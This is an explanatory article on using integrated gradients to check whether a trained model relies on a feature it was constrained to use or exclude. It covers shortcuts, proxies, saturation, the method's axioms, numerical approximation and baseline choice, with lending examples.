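# Using integrated gradients to check that a trained model depends on the input feature it was constrained to use

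## What it means for an output to depend on a feature

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for dividing a neural network's output among its input features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed it as a way to explain single predictions, for instance by finding the pixels that account for an image classifier's label. Developers sometimes add a penalty, extra data or a change of architecture to constrain which features a model uses. A hospital, for example, may want a classifier to use the lungs in an X-ray and ignore the marks that identify the scanner. Such a constraint can fail without making the model less accurate. IG can also help detect this failure, because the number it assigns to each feature is evidence about whether the constraint took effect.

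### Models, gradients and attributions

A trained model is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d), one for each input feature, and returns a score *f*(*x*). In an image the features are pixel values. In a loan application they might be income, age, the amount requested and a number assigned to the postcode. For a classifier, the score is usually the raw number for one class, before any conversion to a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this convention. Training adjusts the function's internal parameters until its scores match the known labels. After training, the parameters are fixed, so *f* no longer changes.

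The output depends on a feature if, for at least one input, changing only that feature changes the output. Many papers call this "reliance". Dependence is a property of the model's function alone. Income may well be the reason people repay their loans, but a model with no income term in its formula does not depend on income.

The gradient is the slope of the score in each feature at a given input:

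∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ = lim (*h* → 0) of [*f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ + *h* in place of *x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)] / *h*

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the slope of the output with respect to a feature as the relative change in the output for an infinitesimal change in the input. In a linear model, *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the slopes are the coefficients and are the same for every input, whereas in a neural network they vary from one input to the next. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all the features.

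For one input *x*, an attribution method returns a list (*a*₁, …, *a*_d) in which *a*ᵢ is the contribution of feature *i* to the score. Contributions are measured against a baseline *x*′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. IG adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the resulting attributions sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. For the linear model, the attribution to feature *i* is *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′).

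### Why accuracy does not identify the feature

Suppose a lender has two features for each applicant, income (*x*₁) and the average income in the applicant's postcode (*x*₂), both on the same standardised scale. Suppose also that in the lender's records every applicant earned exactly the local average, so that *x*₁ = *x*₂ throughout. Then every model of the form

*f*(*x*) = *w x*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂

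gives each past applicant the same score, whatever the value of *w*. With *w* = 1 the model uses income only, with *w* = 0 postcode only, and with *w* = 0.5 both equally. The training error is identical, and so is the accuracy on any fresh sample from the same population. The models part company over a well-paid applicant from a poor area. With *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = −1 the three scores are 2, −1 and 0.5. Real records never line up this neatly, but a strong correlation is enough to make the differences in accuracy too small to notice.

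The credit bureau Equifax has used postcodes in its Australian credit ratings, according to MPA's *Equifax is now using postcodes in its credit rating decisions*. In that article, a consumer advocate objects that an address is linked to wealth, age and ethnicity. Clint Howen, director of the firm Experity, complained in The New Daily (2022) that the behaviour of an applicant's neighbours can affect whether the applicant gets a loan.

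D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and patient records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same between runs, but performance on specially designed stress tests varied. In some cases, changing only the seed changed which shortcut a model learned.

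A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left, every moon was in the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. The network could therefore use shape, size or position to tell them apart, and no test on similar pictures could show which it used. It had learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing on pictures with the objects moved.

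The same thing happens with photographs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, assembled 2,066 training images in which every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water. They then tested on images of both kinds of bird against both backgrounds. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is about chance. Penalizing use of the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The labels were the same in both cases, so all of the improvement came from the added constraint on which feature to use.

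Some shortcuts raise test accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that used the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on things the photograph did not show. Forbidding such a feature lowers accuracy on the original data, so a developer who sees no drop has some reason to suspect that the constraint failed. In the loan example, however, accuracy is the same whether the constraint worked fully, partly or not at all, so the developer can distinguish these outcomes only by measuring the function itself.

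That measurement has to come from the model that the lender will deploy. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes ten models with nearly identical accuracy on one dataset. When their features were ranked with SHAP, an attribution method based on a formula from game theory, one feature came first in one model and eleventh of twenty in another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a lending example in which income and the ratio of debt to income can each rank as the top factor in about half of 20 retrainings with different seeds. A lender that retrains a model after it passes the check has to run the check again.

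### Three questions about one feature

"Does the model use income?" can mean at least three things, and the answer for a given model can depend on which is meant. For example, a model might ignore postcode and give a score that rises in proportion to income, from 0 at no income to 1 at $50,000, and stays at 1 above that. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of this shape to show where plain gradients go wrong. In this example, the applicant earns $100,000, the baseline is an income of zero, and postcode predicts repayment as well as income does in the training data.

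| Question | What to measure | Result for income |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score change if income changes slightly here? | The gradient at the input | No: the slope is 0 |
| How much of the difference from the baseline is credited to income? | The attribution | All of it: 1 |
| Does accuracy collapse without income? | Accuracy with the feature removed | Yes for this model as it stands; no after retraining, because postcode takes over |

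Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributed to an output, whereas a gradient measures how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. Both are valid ways to rank features, but the rankings can differ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that produce a final capital of 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second investment, because it would add $10 to the final capital and the first would add only $1.05. But if the investor had already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

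For neural networks, the gap between integrated gradients and local behavior can be arbitrarily large. *VARSHAP* (2025) cites a proof that two models can behave identically around an input and still have arbitrarily different integrated gradients there, because they differ elsewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. To learn how a small raise would affect this applicant's result, a developer would therefore compute the gradient at the applicant's own data.

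*Rule of Thumb* (2026) sorts explanation methods by whether a feature's importance means the output's sensitivity to it or its predictive value. Predictive value concerns accuracy over a whole dataset. A common measure of it is permutation importance, which *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) defines as the increase in a model's error when the feature's values are shuffled, without retraining the model. Another method is to remove the feature and train a new model, which can give very different results. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%.

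So most of the collapse came from giving the first network inputs unlike any in its training data. Retraining avoids that problem, but the new model is a different function. If a lender deletes income, retrains and finds accuracy unchanged, the lender has learned that the remaining features can replace income, but not whether the original model used it.

If the function does not depend on a feature, IG gives that feature an attribution of exactly zero for every input and every baseline. A nonzero attribution therefore shows that the function depends on the feature. The function can still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero for one input. For example, if the score rises with income and then falls back to its starting value, the positive and negative slopes cancel along the line from the baseline to the input.

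### Information a model encodes and information its output uses

A neural network computes its score through layers of intermediate numbers, which often contain information that does not affect the score. Researchers look for information in these numbers with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property from them. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the property, but not that the score depends on it.

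Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can recover a feature that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the models for tense, using sentences with and without past-tense main verbs. For one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same architecture was trained on an ordinary sample of equal size. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the word representations the models started with. When the researchers started from random representations instead, probes recovered tense only 60% to 63% of the time.

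*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a model can use a property only if it is extractable, but that extractability does not show use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing for use by removing the property from the model's intermediate representations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In its experiments, a high probing score did not mean the information mattered to the main task.

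Fel and colleagues design their constraints to limit how a model uses a feature, not whether it represents it. In their example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender as long as changing the gender would not change the score. Their bird classifiers show that this is possible. Under three of the penalties, the classifiers largely stopped using the background to name the bird, although a simple detector could still read the background almost perfectly from the last layer. Finding postcode inside a credit model with a probe therefore does not prove that a constraint on using postcode has failed. IG works from the model's score, so it concerns use rather than representation.

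### Requiring a feature and forbidding one

A constraint can require a model to use a feature or forbid it from using one. Exclusion is harder to check than it looks. The attribution to the excluded feature should be zero for every input, but the model can still use a proxy, which is another feature that carries much of the same information.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports on two models of the same loan-default data. In the simple linear model, the interest rate and a flag for past defaults had two of the largest positive coefficients. In the more complex model, the interest rate ranked twelfth of seventeen features and the default flag sixteenth, while the lender's own loan grade, which is a function of interest rate and credit history, ranked second. Near-zero attributions to the default flag are accurate for the complex model, but past defaults still affect its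 score through the grade.

Attribution methods differ in whether they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. A version of SHAP that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index zero, while a version that keeps them gave it some of the credit. Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the model and the second true to the data. IG is true to the model in this sense, since it gives unused features zero. If a lender excludes ethnicity and finds an attribution of zero, the score does not depend on the ethnicity field, but postcode could still be acting as a proxy for ethnicity. To check that, the lender has to look at postcode and at what it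 predicts.

When a model is constrained to use a designated feature, the attributions to other features matter even if there are no proxies. A lender who requires a model to "use income" normally means that the score should depend on income and little else. A nonzero attribution to income is weak evidence of this, because almost any credit model will give income some attribution. Compare two models, *f* = 0.5*x*₁ and *g* = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where *x*₁ is income and *x*₂ is postcode, for an applicant with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero. Income receives 0.5 in both models, but this is the whole score in *f* and only half of it in *g*. Only the attribution to postcode, which is 0 in *f* and 0.5 in *g*, distinguishes the model that obeys the constraint from the one that does not.

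The lender has to compare the sizes of the separate attributions, ignoring their signs, because attributions to the other features can cancel in the total. For example, a model with a third feature, the average rent in the postcode (*x*₃), could compute the score as *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 3*x*₃. For an applicant with all three features at 1, and again a baseline of zero, the attributions are 1, 3 and −3. They sum to 1, so subtracting the income attribution leaves zero, even though an applicant with the same income from an equally prosperous area with cheaper rents would get a different score.

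## How integrated gradients is computed

### Saturation

In the income example, the slope at $100,000 was zero even though income accounted for the whole score. A very small network behaves in the same way. It has one input and one ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). Its function is

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

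which equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. A developer who looked only at that gradient would conclude that the model ignores its one feature.

This flattening, known as saturation, also occurs in large networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured it in GoogleNet, an image classifier. They multiplied every pixel in thirty photographs by a factor α and recorded the probability of the top label as α rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The curve flattened for every photograph, in most cases at about α = 0.2. The raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, flattened too.

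One of their photographs showed a reflex camera, which the network labelled correctly with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need those pixels to label the photograph correctly. They hypothesize that the gradients of important features shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, a model that has thoroughly learned its designated feature could have a small gradient for it, and a check based on gradients would fail the models that obey the constraint best.

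### The formula

On the line from the baseline to the input, the point a fraction α of the way along is *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′), which is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The attribution to feature *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

The integral is the average slope in feature *i* along the line, and the factor in front of it is the feature's distance from its baseline value. Their product, the attribution, has the same units as the score. In the one-ReLU network, the distance is 2, and the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5 and the attribution is 1, which is the full change in the output.

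Because of the distance factor, a feature that has the same value in the input as in the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the model depends on it. This is one reason the choice of baseline matters.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write *g*(α) for the score at the point α. When α grows by a small amount dα, each feature moves by (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)dα, and the score changes by the sum of each movement times its slope:

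*g*′(α) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

The integral of *g*′ from 0 to 1 is *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Integrating the right-hand side one feature at a time gives the sum of the attributions.

A ReLU has a corner where its slope is undefined, so a proof of completeness has to allow for points without a slope. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is not enough, because Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions of bounded steepness, which include common networks, as long as the line does not run along a corner.

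The straight line from the baseline to the input can lie entirely on a corner of the function, where the slope is undefined. For example, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has a corner wherever *x*₁ = *x*₂, so the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never leaves it. This would happen for an applicant whose standardised income equals the standardised average for the postcode. Software still returns a slope there, usually by setting the slope of ReLU at its corner to zero, but the result then depends on how the programmer wrote the function. Writing it as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂ gives all the credit to *x*₂, while the equivalent ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *x*₁ gives it all to *x*₁. Moving the baseline slightly off the corner removes the ambiguity.

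### A worked example

Suppose that a developer has constrained a model to use the feature *c* and to ignore the feature *s*, and that the constraint has partly failed. The trained function is

*F*(*c*, *s*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *c*) + 0.5*cs*

The baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0, and the input is (2, 1), where the score is 2. A point on the line between them has *c* = 2α and *s* = α.

The slope in *c* has two parts. The ReLU part contributes 1 on the first half of the line, where *c* is below 1, and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. The product contributes 0.5*s* = 0.5α, which averages 0.25. The total average slope is 0.75, and multiplying it by the distance *c* moves, which is 2, gives an attribution to *c* of 1.5.

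The slope in *s* is 0.5*c* = α, which averages 0.5 over the path. Since *s* changes by 1, its attribution is 0.5. The two attributions sum to 2, as completeness requires.

The plain gradient at the input is 0.5 for *c* and 1 for *s*, so it ranks the excluded feature first. It correctly describes the effect of a small change at (2, 1), where the ReLU part is flat and *c* acts only through the product. But *c* contributed most of the score of 2 along the path from the baseline. Another common method multiplies each slope at the input by the feature's distance from the baseline. It gives 1 to each feature, and these values also sum to 2, but only by coincidence.

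The function's ReLU term involves only *c* and adds 1 to the score. The product term also adds 1, which IG splits equally between *c* and *s*. Removing *s* would make the product zero and lower the score by 1. This is twice the attribution of 0.5, which is only *s*'s share of the joint effect.

### The axioms

An attribution method is hard to test on a real network because nobody knows the correct attributions. In every experiment Sundararajan and colleagues could think of, a strange result might have come from the altered images, a faulty model or the attribution method itself. They instead stated axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

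| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and their scores differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution |
| Sensitivity (b), or "dummy" | If the function does not depend on a feature, that feature gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Linearity | The attributions for *a f*₁ + *b f*₂ are *a* times those for *f*₁ plus *b* times those for *f*₂ |
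| Completeness | The attributions sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions |

Plain gradients fail sensitivity (a), as the one-ReLU network shows. Two earlier methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid that failure by passing the score backwards through the layers in large steps. Because they work layer by layer, they break implementation invariance. The 2017 paper demonstrates this with two networks:

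ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The two networks compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each of the two earlier methods gives the networks different attributions. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only the function's slopes.

IG also satisfies the other axioms. If the function does not depend on a feature, the slope in that feature is zero everywhere, so its average slope and its attribution are zero. Linearity holds because averages of slopes add. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness because, when only one feature differs from the baseline, all the others have a distance of zero and the whole change in score goes to that one. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this step relies on the distance factor, so completeness does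 not imply sensitivity (a) for attribution methods in general.

Sensitivity (b) is the most useful axiom for checking a constraint, because it makes a nonzero attribution proof that the model depends on the feature. Implementation invariance matters when a developer compares a constraint imposed by a penalty with one imposed by a change of architecture. If the two models compute the same function, a method without this property could give them different attributions and wrongly suggest that they depend on the feature differently.

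### Do the axioms single out integrated gradients?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is the only method that satisfies all their axioms. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together. A path method adds up slopes, as IG does, along a route from the baseline to the input, but the route need not be straight. They then claimed that the straight line, which IG uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry.

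In economics, a cost-sharing rule divides the total cost of a service among participants who each demand some amount of it. If features stand for participants and the score stands for the cost, IG is the rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. It is related to the better-known Shapley value, which is the average amount a participant adds to the cost when participants are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains the connection. Suppose each feature's change from baseline to input is divided into many tiny steps, and the Shapley value is computed with every step as a separate participant. As the steps shrink, almost all the random orders stay close to the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth function the result approaches IG.

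Both claims are wrong as stated. The first relies on an economic theorem, published by Eric Friedman in 2004, that covers costs that never fall when demand rises and shares that are never negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the proof fails for neural networks, because a network's score can rise or fall with a feature. Using a path that doubles back satisfies all four axioms but can give a negative attribution for a function that only increases, which cannot happen with a path that moves steadily forward. They fixed this by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the score never decreases as features move from the baseline towards the input.

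Even the repaired theorem allows averages over many forward-moving paths, including the Shapley value, which also preserves symmetry. The 2017 paper acknowledged this alternative and objected mainly to the computation it requires, since *n* features can be ordered in *n*! ways and a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features. IG and the Shapley value can disagree on simple functions. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi report that IG assigns 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, whereas the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46.

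Lerma and Lucas found the error in the second claim. Symmetry restricts a method only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so it doesn't apply to an applicant with an income of 2 and a postcode average of −1. They constructed a path that preserves symmetry but is straight only when this condition holds and curved otherwise. They described it as artificial and saw no reason to prefer it to the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a less artificial path, which adapts to the model to reduce noise, and proves that it also preserves symmetry.

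Later proofs used additional axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi added two. Scale invariance requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the attributions alone. Proportionality requires that if the score depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, the attributions be proportional to the features' values. Lundstrom and colleagues found that this proof also depended on results for costs that never fall. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave several sets of axioms that do single out IG:

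- Among methods that use a single forward-moving path, symmetry and scale invariance are sufficient.
- Among all methods that use a baseline, proportionality and scale invariance are sufficient when combined with linearity, completeness and the axiom against negative attributions.
- Another set consists of linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and a rule about slopes. If the slope in one feature is never greater than the slope in another, its attribution per unit of distance must not be greater either. For networks with corners, the proof needs either the axiom against negative attributions or a version of the slope rule that does not require derivatives.
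- The last set specifies how to divide a product of powers and requires the method to behave consistently when polynomials approximate a smooth function. For *x*₁¹⁰⁰*x*₂ with a baseline of zero, IG gives *x*₁ a share of 100/101, in line with the number of times it appears in the product. The Shapley value gives each feature half.

So IG is unique for anyone who accepts one of these sets, but a developer doesn't have to accept any of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for dividing the return on pooled investments than for explaining a model, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

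Despite this dispute, a nonzero attribution proves that the model depends on the feature, whichever path the developer chose, because every path method gives zero to a feature that the function does not use. The size of the attribution, however, can depend on the path. In the worked example, sensitivity (b) and completeness together assign the whole ReLU term to *c*, but methods can divide the product differently. A path that moves *s* first and then *c* gives *s* nothing, a path that moves *c* first gives *s* the full 1, and IG gives *s* 0.5. A developer who sets a maximum share of the score for the excluded feature is therefore relying partly on a convention about how to divide joint effects.

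### Adding up the gradients in steps

For most networks the integral has no simple formula, so software replaces it with an average over *m* points on the line:

1. Choose evenly spaced values of α, for example 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m*, …, (*m* − 1)/*m*.
2. At each value, compute the blended input *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) and the gradient there.
3. Average the slopes for each feature and multiply by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ.

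These values of α are the left ends of *m* equal intervals. The formula in the 2017 paper uses the right ends, from 1/*m* to 1. The trapezoidal rule averages the two versions, at the cost of one extra point. For the worked example, where the exact attributions are 1.5 and 0.5, the results are:

| Points on the line | Attribution to *c* | Attribution to *s* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, left ends | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
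| 5, right ends | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 10, left ends | 1.45 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 100, left ends | 1.495 | 0.495 | 1.99 |
| 6, trapezoidal rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

With five left ends, the total is exactly right but both attributions are wrong. Three of the five points (α = 0, 0.2 and 0.4) fall before the corner in the ReLU, although the corner is halfway along the line, and this adds 0.2 to the attribution of *c*. The slopes of the product rise along the line, so using left ends underestimates them and lowers each feature's attribution by 0.1. These errors cancel in the total. With ten points, each attribution is closer to the truth but the total is off by 5%, so a developer who judged by the total alone would choose the less accurate attributions.

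The usual test of accuracy is whether the attributions add up to approximately the difference in scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and using more steps if it fails. They found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral within 5%, although a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the total attribution and the difference in scores equals the numerical error of the integral, and therefore recommends the gap as a measure of accuracy. But this integral is for all features combined, so errors in single features can be of any size as long as they cancel.

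Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how large these errors are in practice. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers has a constant gradient between one corner on the line and the next. Their algorithm finds every corner, takes one gradient per segment, multiplies it by the segment's length in each feature, and adds up the results, which gives IG exactly. The one-ReLU network has two segments of length 1, with slopes 1 and 0, so the sum is 1. They applied the algorithm to three classifiers of small colour photographs, using every test image and a black baseline. They also ran the usual approximation with enough steps for the total to match approximately, and its attributions still had a mean relative error of 25% to 45%. The trapezoidal rule was considerably more accurate with fewer points.

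More steps reduce the error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error of sums over left ends. The limit is half the sum, over all intervals, of the interval's width squared times the rate at which the slope is changing there. For *s* in the worked example, the slope is α, which changes at a rate of 1. Five intervals of width 0.2 give ½ × 5 × 0.04 = 0.1, which is exactly the error in the table. Doubling the number of intervals halves the error. Placing more points where the slope changes fastest should also reduce the error, and the paper's method does this. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports that uneven spacing greatly helped its own variant of IG but made only a minor difference to the ordinary method.

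Recent papers vary widely in the number of steps they use. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to paths through a network's layers, and checks individual contributions as well as the total. On 1,012 images, the error in the total was below 1% even at the lowest step count. On the vast majority of images, the highest-ranked paths at 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with those at 512. This agreement is much better than Sotoudeh and Thakur found, but the networks differ, and a ranking can be stable while the contributions behind it still change as steps are added. For a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

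A developer can check the accuracy of a single attribution by doubling the number of steps until the attributions to the designated and excluded features stop changing. In the worked example, the excluded feature's share of the total is 20% when the gradient is evaluated at the left ends of five steps, 30% when it is evaluated at the right ends, and 25% when the integral is computed exactly. A developer who tolerated a share of up to 22% and used the left ends would pass a model that should fail.

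If the function does not depend on *s*, every slope in *s* is zero, so the sum is zero for any number of steps. But numerical error can also make the sum zero when the exact attribution is not, because the slope may be nonzero only in a short stretch between two of the points where it is computed.

### Logit or probability

The developer also has to decide which output to explain. A logit is a classifier's raw score for a class. With two classes, the probability of the first is σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the first logit minus the second. The system may then turn the probability into a decision, such as approving a loan if the probability is above 0.5. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether explanations of these separate outputs of one model agree.

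IG works on logits and probabilities, but it cannot explain the yes-or-no decision itself. The decision has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps, so the computed attributions are all zero even when the input and the baseline get different decisions. The 2017 paper defines IG for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, while many later papers use logits.

In a logistic regression, where *z* is a weighted sum of the features, the choice changes only the scale. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give a closed formula for IG in models with a single layer. For logistic regression, with weights *w*ᵢ and probability *p* = σ(*z*), it follows from the chain rule:

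IGᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)] / [*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*′)]

The fraction is the same for every feature, so each feature's share of the total is the same for the probability as for *z*.

In a deeper network the shares can change. If *z* is *F* from the worked example, the probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.88 at the input, and IG on the probability gives about 0.30 to *c* and 0.08 to *s*. The excluded feature's share is then about 21%, compared with 25% for IG on *z*. It is smaller because σ flattens as *z* rises, from a slope of 0.25 at the baseline to about 0.10 at the input. Changes near the input end of the line therefore count for less, and most of the effect of *s* occurs there. Neither figure is more correct, but a limit on the excluded feature's share means something different for each output, and comparing two models makes sense only if both are measured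 on the same output.

IG on a single logit can also be wrong about whether a feature matters. Suppose a lender's model has a logit for approval equal to income and a logit for refusal equal to the postcode average. IG on the approval logit gives postcode exactly zero, but the probability of approval is σ(income − postcode), so applicants from richer areas are less likely to get a loan. Conversely, if the logits are income + postcode for approval and postcode for refusal, the approval logit depends on postcode, but postcode cancels in the difference between the logits and doesn't affect the probability.

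The difference between the two logits gives the right answer in both cases because it depends on exactly the same features as the probability, and it avoids the flattening that σ adds. With more than two classes, a feature can affect the probabilities through any pair of logits, so showing that a model ignores a feature requires comparing one class's logit with each of the others.

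## The baseline and the path

Besides the output to explain, the developer has to choose the baseline, and this choice can settle the result of a check by itself.

### Features that equal their baseline value

The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) in the formula gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel, even if the black pixels make up the object. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows this with a photograph of black jets, in which IG gives the jets little importance although they are what the network is classifying. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. If a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's blood sugar is 0, a baseline of zeros gives blood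 sugar no share of the patient's high risk score.

Integrated gradients gives a feature an attribution of 0 whenever its value equals the baseline, which happens often with binary features. Suppose a lender has constrained a model to use a flag *d*, which is 1 for applicants who have defaulted and 0 for everyone else, and the trained model is *f* = 1 − 0.8*d*. With a baseline of 0, the flag gets an attribution of 0 for every applicant with a clean record. If the lender instead stores the flag as *c* = 1 − *d*, the model becomes *f* = 0.2 + 0.8*c*, and the flag gets an attribution of 0.8 for the same applicants. Their scores have not changed, but the baseline now represents someone who has defaulted. Since most applicants have clean records, the feature could fail the check under the first coding and pass under the second.

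A model that uses an excluded feature can pass the check in the same way. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a network that reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, from images whose top left corner encodes the digit *y* as a brightness of 255*y*/9. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network depended heavily on it. The corner is black when the digit is 0, so IG with a black baseline would give it exactly zero attribution on every image of a 0. A developer who had meant to exclude the corner and checked only those images would wrongly conclude that the network did not use it.

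A feature gets an attribution of zero when it equals its baseline value, even if the model depends on it. In the software's output, this zero looks the same as the zero for a feature that the model ignores. To tell them apart, the developer can count the test inputs in which the feature differs from its baseline value and average the attributions over those inputs only.

### What each baseline measures

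| Baseline | What the attributions explain | Where they are zero or small |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The difference from an all-zero input | Features with the value 0 |
| Dataset mean | The difference from an average case | Features near their average |
| Dataset minimum | The rise from the lowest value of every feature | Features at their lowest value |
| Random noise | The difference from a meaningless input | A few features, which vary from draw to draw |
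| Blurred copy | The effect of the image's detail | Smooth areas |
| Zero embedding or padding token | The difference from a text without words | Padding in the input |
| Training examples, averaged | The difference from the data as a whole | Features whose contributions cancel across examples |

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the developer prepared the data. For raw pixels, zero is black. If the developer standardised the features, zero is the dataset mean. Two developers who both report "a zero baseline" may therefore have used different ones.

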